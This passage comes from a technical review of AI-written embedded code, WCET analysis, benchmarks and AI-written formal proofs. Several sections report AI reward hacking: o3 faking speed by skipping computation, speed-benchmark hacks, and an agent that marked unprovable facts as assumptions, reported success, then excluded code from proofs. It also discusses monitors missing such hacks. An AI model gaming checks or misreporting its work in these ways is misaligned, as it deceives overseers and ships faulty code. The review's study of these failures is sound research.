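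Of the 132 encoder violations, 68 were of an advisory rule that a function should have only one exit. Code that breaks this rule can still have a reliable WCET bound. Three other violations were potentially much more serious because they involved calculations that could produce an invalid memory address. They were in decoders that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had added without being asked.

Checksum programs had far fewer violations in Öztop's study than in Umer's, but this is weak evidence that models improved. Öztop used a different language and standard, specified the algorithm in detail and did not count violations in test code.

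Dunne (2026), in *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems*, examined AI-written networking code and likewise found that models performed poorly on tasks that work directly with memory. Dunne argues that existing C benchmarks understate this difficulty because they contain too few realistic problems, and introduces a new set of tasks, EmbedEvalC, to address this.

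### A "worst-case execution time" of 8.6 milliseconds

*Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025) reports a "worst-case execution time" of 8.6 milliseconds for embedded code written by GPT-4. The code performed tasks that read sensors and handle network messages. It ran on FreeRTOS, a small operating system for microcontrollers, inside an emulator called QEMU. The reported time is for the code after several AI agents had helped to find and correct problems.

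This figure is an observed maximum, not a WCET bound. Abtahi and Azim define the WCET as the largest of the execution times t₁ to tₙ that they measured in n runs:

WCET = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

They also used static analysis, but to look for programming errors, not to calculate execution times.

Emulation makes the figure even less useful for a real device. QEMU translates a program's instructions to run on an ordinary computer, but it does not reproduce how long they take on a particular microcontroller. Abtahi and Azim acknowledge that emulation cannot fully capture a real device's timing and plan to test physical boards.

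The precision of the result is also questionable. They measured time with a FreeRTOS function that counts whole clock ticks, which commonly last 1 millisecond. To measure 8.6 milliseconds in a single run, they would have needed a much shorter tick. Otherwise the figure may be an average of several runs, and at least one of them could have taken longer than 8.6 milliseconds.

The experiment can still show whether the corrections made the code faster under the same test conditions. The longest time was 12.8 milliseconds without the additional agents, and the full system reduced it by about a third. An agent that worked only on performance reduced it slightly more, to 8.4 milliseconds.

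### Returning test results to the model

A repair loop sends the results of a test or analysis back to a model, asks for a new version and tests that version. Umer tried one round of this with individual MISRA violations. When the prompt quoted the line and the rule it broke, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini each corrected the violation. However, Gemini's answer also contained new placeholder versions of the checksum functions, so engineers would have to check the whole program again.

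*Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the speed experiments. Its system, PerfOrch, uses different models to write, correct and speed up code. PerfOrch accepts a faster version only if that version passes all the tests and the measured improvement exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it keeps the earlier version and tries another model.

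Chen and colleagues tested PerfOrch on 4,640 problems in five programming languages. On average, it sped up 75% of the programs that solved their problems, and the average speedup was 1.18 (about 15% less execution time). When they replaced all five models with newer ones, the new models still had different strengths, so the benefit of combining models may last as they improve.

*PerfAgent* (2026) applies a similar idea to large codebases. Its agents repeatedly revise the code using information from a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time.

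A loop that rewards lower measured times can make the worst case slower. Suppose a controller looks up one of 500 sensor settings by binary search, which takes at most 9 comparisons. A model might replace this with a hash table, which calculates where to store each setting from its name. A typical lookup would then take one or two comparisons, so the new version would look faster in most tests. But a simple hash table could store all 500 settings in the same place, and a lookup could then take 500 comparisons.

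PerfOrch can also reduce memory use, but it measures the average over a run, which can mislead in the same way. A program that uses 10 kilobytes for 99 milliseconds and 200 kilobytes for 1 millisecond averages about 12 kilobytes, but it would fail on a device with 64 kilobytes of memory.

Better instructions can make AI-written code faster before any testing begins. When Li and colleagues gave models examples of common causes of slow code, the models wrote faster programs in most cases. Asking the models to reason step by step was less effective and sometimes made the code slower.

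A static analyzer could give a model more useful feedback for real-time code. When CrossCheck cannot bound a loop, it reports a likely cause, such as a variable with no known range. Dall'Olio also provides a script that compares two versions of a program and rejects the new one if a function no longer has a bound or its bound has grown too much. But Dall'Olio evaluated the tool mainly on existing programs, not on code that models wrote for the experiment.

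### The missing WCET experiment

No published study appears to have run a sound WCET analyzer on a set of AI-written programs and compared the bounds with those for human-written code, so nobody knows how often a current model writes code that passes its functional tests but has no WCET bound or one that exceeds its deadline.

The equipment for such an experiment is inexpensive. The timing analysis would need only LLTA (the analyzer by Hölscher and colleagues) and one of the microcontrollers it supports. Researchers could start with 30 small control tasks, such as filtering a sensor signal or decoding a message. Each task would need a deadline, a stack limit and a stated range for every input. Several current models would write ten versions of each program, and experienced embedded programmers would write their own from the same instructions.

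Half the prompts should state the deadline and ask for bounded loops, and the other half should describe only what the program does. Comparing the results would show how much stating these requirements changes the code.

The researchers would compile all the code with the same settings and discard any program that failed its functional tests. For the rest, they would record whether LLTA could find a bound without help. If it could not, a person who had not seen the model's explanation would try to supply the missing loop bounds. A separate tool would calculate stack use. The researchers would also time each program on the microcontroller, using both ordinary inputs and inputs from a search for slow cases.

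| WCET bound | Longest measured time | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Within the deadline | Within the deadline | The program meets its deadline if the analysis's assumptions hold |
| Above the deadline | Within the deadline | Unresolved: the bound may be too high, or the tests may have missed a slow path |
| Above the deadline | Above the deadline | The program can miss its deadline |
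| None | Within the deadline | Unresolved: the code needs more information or a rewrite |
| Within the deadline | Above the deadline | The analysis or one of its inputs is wrong |

Comparing AI-written and human-written versions of the same task would help explain the unresolved cases. If LLTA's bounds were too high for both, the cause might be the analyzer or the task. If LLTA could bound only the human-written versions, the cause would more likely be how the models wrote the code.

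Ten versions of each of 30 tasks would give 300 programs per model. If 10% of them had no acceptable bound, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 7% to 13%, assuming the programs were independent. Versions of the same task would probably share some faults, so the true uncertainty would be greater. Adding tasks would reduce it more than adding versions of each task.

In a second stage, the researchers could return the results to the models for up to five rounds of repair. The models would receive only measured times for one group of programs, and the analyzer's bounds and warnings for the other. Only people could edit the loop bounds, and a reviewer would recheck them after each change. The researchers would then test both groups on new inputs and compute new bounds to see whether the analyzer's feedback reduced the worst case more than measured times did.

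## Experiments on whether tests, rewards and reviewers notice unstated requirements

Until somebody runs that WCET experiment, the closest evidence comes from studies of other requirements that functional tests leave out, such as security and ease of maintenance. The way developers train coding models is also a reason to expect such gaps.

### Training on test results

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic scorer grades each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), the leading coding agents learn this way on tasks from real software projects, and a task counts as solved if the code passes the test suite.

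Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a function that decodes a sensor message, and only four of them put a limit on the main loop. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. One common training method then makes the model more or less likely to produce similar attempts, in proportion to each attempt's score minus the group's average.

If three of the four attempts of each kind pass, the average is 0.75, so each pass counts +0.25 and each failure −0.75. The attempts with a limit total (3 × 0.25) − 0.75 = 0, and so do those without one. Training therefore favours neither kind, although a WCET analysis needs the limit.

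Training can even discourage the limit. Suppose two of the four attempts with a limit set it too low for one of the test messages and fail, while all four attempts without a limit pass. The average reward is still 0.75. Relative to that average, the attempts with a limit now total (2 × 0.25) − (2 × 0.75) = −1, and the others total +1.

Test suites often stop a program that runs for too long, so training penalizes very slow code. But a function that takes 2 milliseconds and one that takes 200 both pass a 10-second cutoff. Models also learn from human-written code before this stage, so they may write bounded loops without being rewarded for it.

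*TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, suggests that agents may recognize an unstated requirement and still skip it. Test-based rewards give no credit for untested behaviour, and the software that runs the agent often instructs it to make minimal changes.

### How teams lose track of a deadline

A controller's deadline can go unchecked for three reasons, and each needs a different repair.

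| What went wrong | Example | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the requirement | The prompt describes the output but gives no deadline | The specification |
| Nobody measured it | The prompt gives a 10-millisecond deadline, but the tests check only the output | The tests or the analysis |
| The model exploited the measurement | The tests time 20 fixed messages, and the model adds a shortcut for those messages | The way the team measures time |

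Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the intended task. It can be hard to distinguish from a bug that the tests miss. In *Investigating reward hacking*, a report by the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, many apparent hacks were genuine but buggy attempts at the task that passed because the tests covered too little.

### Grading the same code twice

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 feature requests in open-source Python projects. The requests described what each feature should do but not how to make it secure. The researchers ran separate tests for function and security.

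The best functional score came from Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, running in an agent program called SWE-agent. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks but both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

One of these faults was in the timing of a password check that the agent wrote for Django, a popular framework for building websites. A secure check takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version gave the right answer, but it returned immediately if the account had no usable password, so an attacker could use the response time to find out which usernames exist.

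These rates do not show that AI-written code is less secure than human-written code. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human developers had first written with a vulnerability, so mistakes were easy to make on these tasks.

The results also suggest that models that solve more tasks do not necessarily write more secure code. Gemini 3 Pro solved at least twice as many tasks as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of three agent programs. But on tasks that all four tested models solved, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for the older model. This fits the explanation about rewards, although other differences between the models could also explain it.

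METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgement of software maintainers (METR, 2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The models passed the automated tests in about 56% of attempts. The maintainers would have accepted about 21% of attempts, if every change that failed the tests is counted as a rejection. They also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. After METR adjusted for this, the models' acceptance rate was about 32%, which is 24 percentage points below their test pass rate.

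Some changes were rejected for poor style, others because they broke other code or did not fix the original problem. The agents had only one attempt and received no feedback, so METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what models can do. The test score is also uncertain, because OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the benchmark behind it has flawed tests and that some of its material has leaked into models' training data.

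Newer models still have trouble with requirements that nobody spells out. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses tasks and grading criteria written by open-source maintainers. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, added criteria for "thoroughness", such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt does not mention. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would stop a maintainer from merging it. These are some of the scores on this version and the previous one:

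| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These scores come from different tasks, whereas the two SusVibes scores are for the same code. The newer tasks also require larger changes, with reference solutions that modify 89% more lines on average, so unstated requirements may explain only part of the drop.

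*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that a functional test would miss. The task was to send every warning through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line would go to the new destination.

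### What carries over to timing

These experiments show that a good functional score is weak evidence that code meets a requirement the tests omit. None of them measured worst-case execution times, so their percentages are not estimates of how often AI-written code misses a deadline.

The security results are probably the closest comparison, because ordinary tests are unlikely to include either an attacker's input or the input that makes a program run longest. The maintainers' judgements are less applicable to timing, because a maintainer can recognize poor style by reading source code but cannot determine its WCET that way. However, a static analyzer can check a stated deadline against every path through the code, and no equivalent check exists for maintainability.

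Grading a model on unstated requirements may also be unfair. *Relic* (2026) argues that a benchmark may hide its tests but should state its requirements. If the specification is for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, a test can use a JSON file that the model has never seen, but it should not require a third format.

By this standard, missing a 10-millisecond deadline that nobody mentioned does not count as a failure. But if the prompt says the code is for a hard real-time system, a competent programmer would know that its loops need limits. *TestJack* treats an implicit requirement as inferable if most models meet it without being told. That rule could excuse a fault that most models share, and *TestJack* acknowledges that some requirements it classes as ambiguous may be clear but widely skipped.

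### Higher speed scores without faster programs

Speed benchmarks measure a nonfunctional property, but models have raised their scores without making the program faster. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program it wrote appeared to run almost infinitely fast because it skipped the calculation.

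METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. In the second set, the model could see the whole scoring program, which may have made hacking easier. METR excludes the successful hacks it detects from its reported results.

Two benchmarks devoted to speed found the problem more widely:

- **GSO** asks models to speed up real programs. Shetty and Jain (2025) report that 30% of a model's solutions were hacks on average, and that 18% of attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. They now use GPT-5 to judge each solution several times and take a majority vote. The GSO leaderboard shows a separate score that penalizes the hacks this system detects.
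- **SOL-ExecBench** asks for fast programs for NVIDIA's graphics processors. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, report that their checks flagged 14.5% of an AI system's submissions. They removed tasks with loopholes, made the measurements harder to manipulate and added an AI judge. A person also reviews any solution before it becomes part of the benchmark's baseline.

The two rates are not directly comparable because the models, tasks and detection methods differ. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the cases their system flagged as hacks, which can reveal false positives but not the hacks it missed.

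It isn't always clear what counts as a hack. *PERFOPT-Bench* describes an agent that worked out how the benchmark checked a program and tailored the code to those checks, but it also notes that tailoring a program to a fixed workload can be sound engineering. *SpecBench* (2026) measures speed on two sets of inputs, only one of which the agent can use. It counts an optimization as a hack if it improves the result on the set the agent can use but not on the other.

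For a hard real-time system, the stated input range provides a stricter test. Code that is fast only for 16-byte messages is acceptable if the system guarantees that every message is 16 bytes long. If longer messages can arrive, the code must meet its deadline for those too, however rarely they occur in testing.

### Stating the requirement in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what is required, but this has had limited success. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet three kinds of security instruction:

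| Instruction | Passed functional tests | Passed functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|
| A general reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Identify the likely weaknesses before writing the code | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Avoid a specific weakness, named in the prompt | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Naming the exact weakness produced only about six additional secure solutions across 186 tasks. Both of the more detailed instructions also reduced the number of working solutions.

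*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-written repairs met requirements that the prompt stated explicitly, taken from maintainers' comments on real changes. For example, an error message rejecting an unsupported type of data had to name the type. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these, about a third, broke the stated requirement. The researchers selected tasks where a natural repair could work and still break the requirement, so the rate may be lower in ordinary work.

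Telling a model not to cheat can also fail. METR tried several such instructions with o3, running each 20 times, and they made almost no difference. When METR asked afterwards whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. It had understood the request, so a clearer explanation alone would probably not have solved the problem. These results come from one 2025 model on one task, and newer models may respond differently.

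Cognition reports that current models are very good at following long, careful specifications. It cites a task from another benchmark whose instructions include a required speedup and a warning that a hidden test will measure it. A prompt for real-time code could likewise include the deadline, the input ranges and the name of the analyzer that will check the result. But the team would still need to rerun the functional tests. In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve nonfunctional qualities of existing code without changing what it does. At most 70.0% of the valid results passed every check that the code still worked.

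### Human and AI reviewers

The maintainers in METR's study found problems the automated tests had missed, so human review adds information. But the maintainers would also have rejected almost a third of the human-written changes their projects had accepted. Some of this disagreement probably reflects changing standards or personal taste. A single reviewer's approval is therefore uncertain evidence, even for properties visible in the code.

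Reviewing speed improvements is harder. METR notes that telling a clever optimization from a fragile trick often requires subject knowledge. For a real-time system, the reviewer also needs to know the schedule. In the example of three tasks sharing a processor, a reviewer reading only task 2's code could not tell that an extra millisecond makes task 3 late.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes reward hacking easy, found that a language model was highly effective at detecting it in unambiguous cases. Adding tests that the agent had not seen improved detection only slightly. AI reviewers can also find faults that people have missed. While checking tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, one of Cognition's agents discovered a security vulnerability in a project's existing code, and human reviewers confirmed it.

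However, AI reviewers can miss reward hacking. METR compared an AI monitor with a search for suspiciously high scores on the same set of runs. Together they found five cases, of which the monitor missed one and the search missed two. There may have been other cases that both missed. None of these studies tested whether an AI reviewer can recognize code that will miss a deadline. Researchers could measure this by planting known timing faults in programs and counting how many the reviewer finds.

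### Adding a check to the reward

Developers could instead reward the property directly, for example by giving an attempt a score of 1 only if it passes the tests and an analyzer computes a WCET bound within the deadline. Suppose that, in the example of eight attempts, three of each kind pass the tests, but the analyzer can bound only those with a loop limit. The average score is then 0.375. Relative to this average, the attempts with a limit total (3 × 0.625) − 0.375 = 1.5 and the others total −1.5, so training now favours the limit.

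A model may learn to exploit the new check as well. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. It suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scorer and then fixing them, which avoids rewarding concealment. But fixing a scorer may not remove habits that a model has already learned. Gui tested models in a setting where the answers were unavailable, and nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems.

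Reward hacking is not inevitable, at least in small experiments. EleutherAI could not produce high rates of it in any training run it could feasibly study.

A sound WCET bound is also harder to exploit than a set of timed runs. Suppose a function takes up to 5,000 cycles, and a model adds a 30-cycle check that recognizes the 20 test messages and returns a stored answer in another 20 cycles. The longest measured time falls from 5,000 cycles to 50, but the WCET bound rises from 5,000 cycles to at least 5,030 because it must also cover every other message.

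Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do the required work, and any program measured as faster triggers an audit. The audit covers the calculated minimum as well as the program, because the calculation uses the size of the data but not its values, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts.

A model could also game a WCET bound by lowering a loop-bound annotation or exploiting an error in the analyzer. It could also meet the deadline by leaving out part of the work, which the functional tests might not detect. Developers who reward a bound would therefore need to keep its assumptions outside the model's control and check separately that the code works correctly. The model would then have fewer ways to cheat than with timed runs, where it may be able to exploit any difference between the test inputs and real ones.

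## Experiments in which AI writes machine-checked proofs about code

A sound analyzer is hard to cheat because it covers every run, but it handles only the properties it was built for. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof about a program, written in a formal language, that a small trusted program called a checker verifies step by step. Such a proof can cover almost any property engineers can state precisely. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing these proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

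With a machine-checked proof, engineers don't have to trust whoever wrote the code or the proof. They still have to trust the checker, the formal model of the machine or programming language, and the specification, which states what the proof establishes. If the specification omits a requirement, the checker will accept a valid proof even if the code violates that requirement.

### A contract for a small function

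A contract is a specification written into the code itself. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) points out that engineers can use the same contract for tests, which evaluate it during a run, and for proofs. This function finds the highest of up to 500 sensor readings:

```c
/* Precondition:  1 <= n <= 500, and r holds n readings  */
/* Postcondition: the result is >= each of r[0] to r[n-1] */
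int highest(const int r[], int n) {
    int best = r[0];
    int i = 1;
    /* Invariant: 1 <= i <= n, and best >= r[0] to r[i-1] */
    /* Variant:   n - i                                   */
    while (i < n) {
        if (r[i] > best)
            best = r[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return best;
}
```

The precondition is what the caller must guarantee, and the postcondition is what the function guarantees in return. The loop invariant is a statement that holds before the first pass and after every pass. It lets a proof cover any number of passes in three steps:

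1. Before the first pass, `i` is 1 and `best` is `r[0]`, so the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds at the start of a pass, it also holds at the end. The loop test guarantees that `i` is less than `n`, so `r[i]` exists. After the pass, `best` is at least `r[i]` too, and `i` has risen by 1 to at most `n`.
3. When the loop ends, `i` is no longer less than `n`, and the invariant limits it to `n`, so it equals `n`. The invariant then gives the postcondition.

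The loop variant is a whole number that never goes below zero and falls on every pass, so the loop must end. Here it starts at `n - 1` and falls by 1 each time, which limits the loop to 499 passes. A proof that a loop ends can also supply the loop bound that a WCET analysis needs.

A function that ignores the readings and always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest value an `int` usually holds, would also satisfy this contract's postcondition. A checker would accept the proof, even though almost any functional test would expose the fault. To rule out such functions, the contract must also require the result to equal one of the readings.

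### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which the company and a partner, Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already existed, so this part of the project tested AI-written proofs rather than AI-written code.

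The project took its specifications from fuzz tests. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Each test needs a harness, a short program that passes the generated bytes to the library. Many open-source projects already maintain harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such tests. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned 239 of these tests into theorems:

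1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically.
3. Claude writes a proof in the language of Rocq, a widely used proof tool, and Rocq's checker verifies it.
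4. If Claude finds a real bug, it corrects the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the corrected program.

The theorem is that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally without an invalid memory access or a failed assertion. Fuzzing could never establish this, because even a 100-byte input has about 10²⁴¹ possible values.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. It puts the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions at about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. No reviewer could read that much, but none needs to, because the checker verifies the proofs.

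Claude found hundreds of bugs during this work. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to generate. OpenNET identifies one of them as a buffer overflow in the XML-parsing library libexpat.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify the operating-system kernel seL4, but that proof is much stronger because it shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires. Claude mostly proved that programs do not crash, although some harnesses also check results, for example by confirming that data is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed. The proofs also took so much computing power that Lim and colleagues list reducing it among the next steps.

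An agent in step 4 could have made a program safe by removing the feature that crashed. To discourage this, the project penalized corrections, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a correction affected, and logged every correction for an audit. Outsiders can recheck only some of the results. Anthropic is publishing proofs for programs that needed no corrections, and Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 libraries. The method does not always succeed, and Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove.

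### Time and memory in the crash theorem

The theorem requires the program to exit, which rules out infinite loops. But as Lim and colleagues describe it, the theorem sets no limit on how long the program takes to exit. A program that ran for an hour on some input would satisfy it, so a proof of the theorem is no evidence that the code meets a deadline.

The theorem partly covers memory use. According to EconoTimes, the model gives each program a fixed amount of memory, so a program that crashes when memory runs out does not satisfy the theorem. A program that requests too much memory, is refused and exits with an orderly error message could still satisfy it. Exiting this way is good behaviour on a desktop computer but a failure in a brake controller.

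The model also covers only single-threaded programs. In the earlier example, the controller's 1,200-byte stack overflowed only when one interrupt handler interrupted another. A proof about a program that runs without interrupts would not rule out this overflow. To use such proofs for embedded code, engineers would have to add interrupts to the model or combine the proof with a stack analysis that includes them.

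### One sequence of calls

A harness calls a library in one particular way, and the proof covers only that way of calling it. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that opens a stream, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and it never crashes. But the library limits each read to the size of the whole stream, when it should use the number of bytes left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read continues 16 bytes past the end.

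The same limitation would matter for real-time code, because a control task runs every few milliseconds and keeps some of its data from one run to the next. A proof about a single run after start-up would not cover the thousandth run, or a counter that overflows after 248 days, as in the Boeing 787.

Lim and colleagues found that harnesses for 29 of the libraries call an average of 22.1% of each library's functions. The researchers had AI agents write broader harnesses, which call functions in any order the documentation allows and reach an average of 89.3% of the functions. Ordinary testing with the broader harnesses found new bugs, which suggests that the narrow ones had missed real faults.

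Nobody has yet proved that programs built with the broader harnesses never crash. These harnesses allow call sequences of any length, so the proof needs an invariant that holds in every state the library can reach. In the stream example, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. Finding such an invariant for a large library is much harder, and Lim and colleagues have published their harnesses as a challenge to other researchers.

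### Agents that write the code and the proof

In other experiments, AI wrote the program as well. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The agents, running GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote encryption routines, network protocols and a messaging program. The proof tool GNATprove verified 49,280 separate statements about the software, including about a tenth for one component that a person had written.

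Philipp directed and reviewed the work but wrote no code or proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar division of work, in which Claude Code completed many complex proof steps but still needed an expert as a "project manager". For one encryption scheme, Philipp spent about six hours supervising, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but this rests on a single comparison.

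For a few components, such as the AES encryption routines, the proofs establish that the code computes the right result. For the network protocols and the newer encryption schemes, they establish only that the code has no run-time errors. Several faults got past the proofs:

| Fault | Why the proofs did not reveal it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| An encoder used the setting for the smallest version of an encryption scheme in every version | They excluded only run-time errors | Official test values for the larger versions |
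| The SSH program combined two values in the wrong order when it calculated encryption keys | Nobody had specified the order | The first encrypted message to another SSH program |
| The agent marked facts it could not prove as assumptions and reported success | GNATprove accepts assumptions without proof | Human review |

After Philipp forbade the agent to use assumptions in this way, it began excluding parts of the code from the proof instead. Exclusions cannot be banned automatically, because some code, such as the code that connects to the network, has to be excluded. A project that relies on proofs therefore needs somebody to review what the proofs assume and which code they leave out.

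Philipp's one timing requirement was for secrecy rather than deadlines. Encryption code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, or an attacker could learn about the key by timing the code. A proof that the output is right cannot show that the timing is constant, so Philipp also required the code to pass two timing tests. A team writing real-time software could add a check with a WCET analyzer in the same way.

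AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, now offers GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI-written code with SPARK proofs. AdaCore promises in *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 2026) that the product "proves every line", but that phrase does not specify which property the proofs establish. GNATprove checks run-time errors, data flow and, where somebody has specified them, outputs. It does not calculate execution times, so a customer whose code must meet deadlines would still need a WCET analysis.

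Testing can show how reliable a proved program is. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved parts of it in Lean, another proof language. One theorem is that decompressing compressed data always restores the original, for data under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an experiment in which Claude attacked the program with 105 million fuzzing runs, after the proofs had been removed so that Claude would not know about them.

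Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is strong evidence that the proofs were worthwhile. The runs did reveal two faults in code that the proofs did not cover:

- **A memory request that was too large.** A 156-byte file can claim to contain several exabytes of data. The part of lean-zip that reads file headers believed the claim, asked for that much memory and crashed. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
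- **A memory block that was too small.** Lean's runtime, the supporting code behind every Lean program, adds 24 bytes to the size of each block requested. For sizes near the largest possible number, the sum wraps round to about 23 bytes, and the program then writes past the end of the block.

The first fault is a resource failure of the kind that matters in embedded systems. Even if the theorem about restoring data had covered the whole program, it would not have ruled out this fault, because it sets no limit on memory use. It also doesn't require the data to get smaller, so a program that merely copied its input would satisfy it.

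Anthropic's project also included some AI-written code. OpenNET reports that the project produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. Its results matched those of the standard interpreter, CPython, for 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the remaining 850 or so were all known special cases. This comparison tests whether the description is accurate, which the proof assumes.

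### When a model writes the specification

Engineers may want a model to write the specification too, since writing one takes skill and time. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) compared five ways of adding specifications to 355 C programs. They used a script with fixed rules, a generator built into Frama-C, and three language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and OLMo 3.1 32B). Each model had one attempt at each program and received no feedback. Frama-C then tried to prove that the programs met their specifications.

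The script and the built-in generator had the highest average success rates and caused few timeouts. DeepSeek came close to the generator, while the other two models did worse. The comparison favours the script and the generator because they were only meant to rule out errors such as division by zero. The models could also try to specify what a program should compute, which is usually harder to prove.

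A high success rate can also be misleading. Beg and colleagues found that some of the models' specifications were trivially true. For example, a postcondition that the result is "either zero or not zero" is easy to prove for any function that returns a number, but proving it establishes nothing about the code. An agent rewarded for each completed proof could learn to write specifications like this.

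Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect similar cases. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that does formal verification, so they have an interest in showing that it needs experts, but most of their examples come from other researchers' studies:

- Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the model from the paper that first described Etcd's method. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.
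- Across leading AI models, such formal models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.
- An agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original.

In another case, a model had to formalize the incorrect claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

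A timing proof could go wrong in the same way. If the contract for `highest` required `n` to be both at least 1 and at most 0, no call could satisfy it, and a checker would accept any bound on the number of passes. A precondition can also be possible to satisfy but too narrow. With `n` limited to 500, the bound of 499 passes is correct, but it doesn't apply to a system that sometimes sends 600 readings. Engineers can guard against both mistakes by having the program check its preconditions during tests on real data.

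In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) use tests to check that a formal model agrees with the code. Their agents copied functions from CPython into Lean and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, the project had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. It also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

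These tests compare outputs, so they cannot show that a copy takes as long as the original. A theorem about the number of steps in the Lean copy might not hold for the C function, and is even less likely to hold for the machine code compiled from it. Anthropic and Theorem avoid this by proving theorems about the compiled program. Philipp's proofs are about the source code and depend on an unverified compiler, a gap that aviation's formal-methods supplement requires manufacturers to close.

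### Proofs about scheduling

Machine-checked proofs already cover schedulability theory, which is one part of timing. Researchers usually prove scheduling results on paper, and *PROVE-RT* (Shahriyar, Ahmed and Al Arafat, 2026) cites several papers that corrected mistakes in earlier published analyses. A manufacturer that relied on a mistaken formula could approve a set of tasks that misses its deadlines, even if it had the right WCET for every task.

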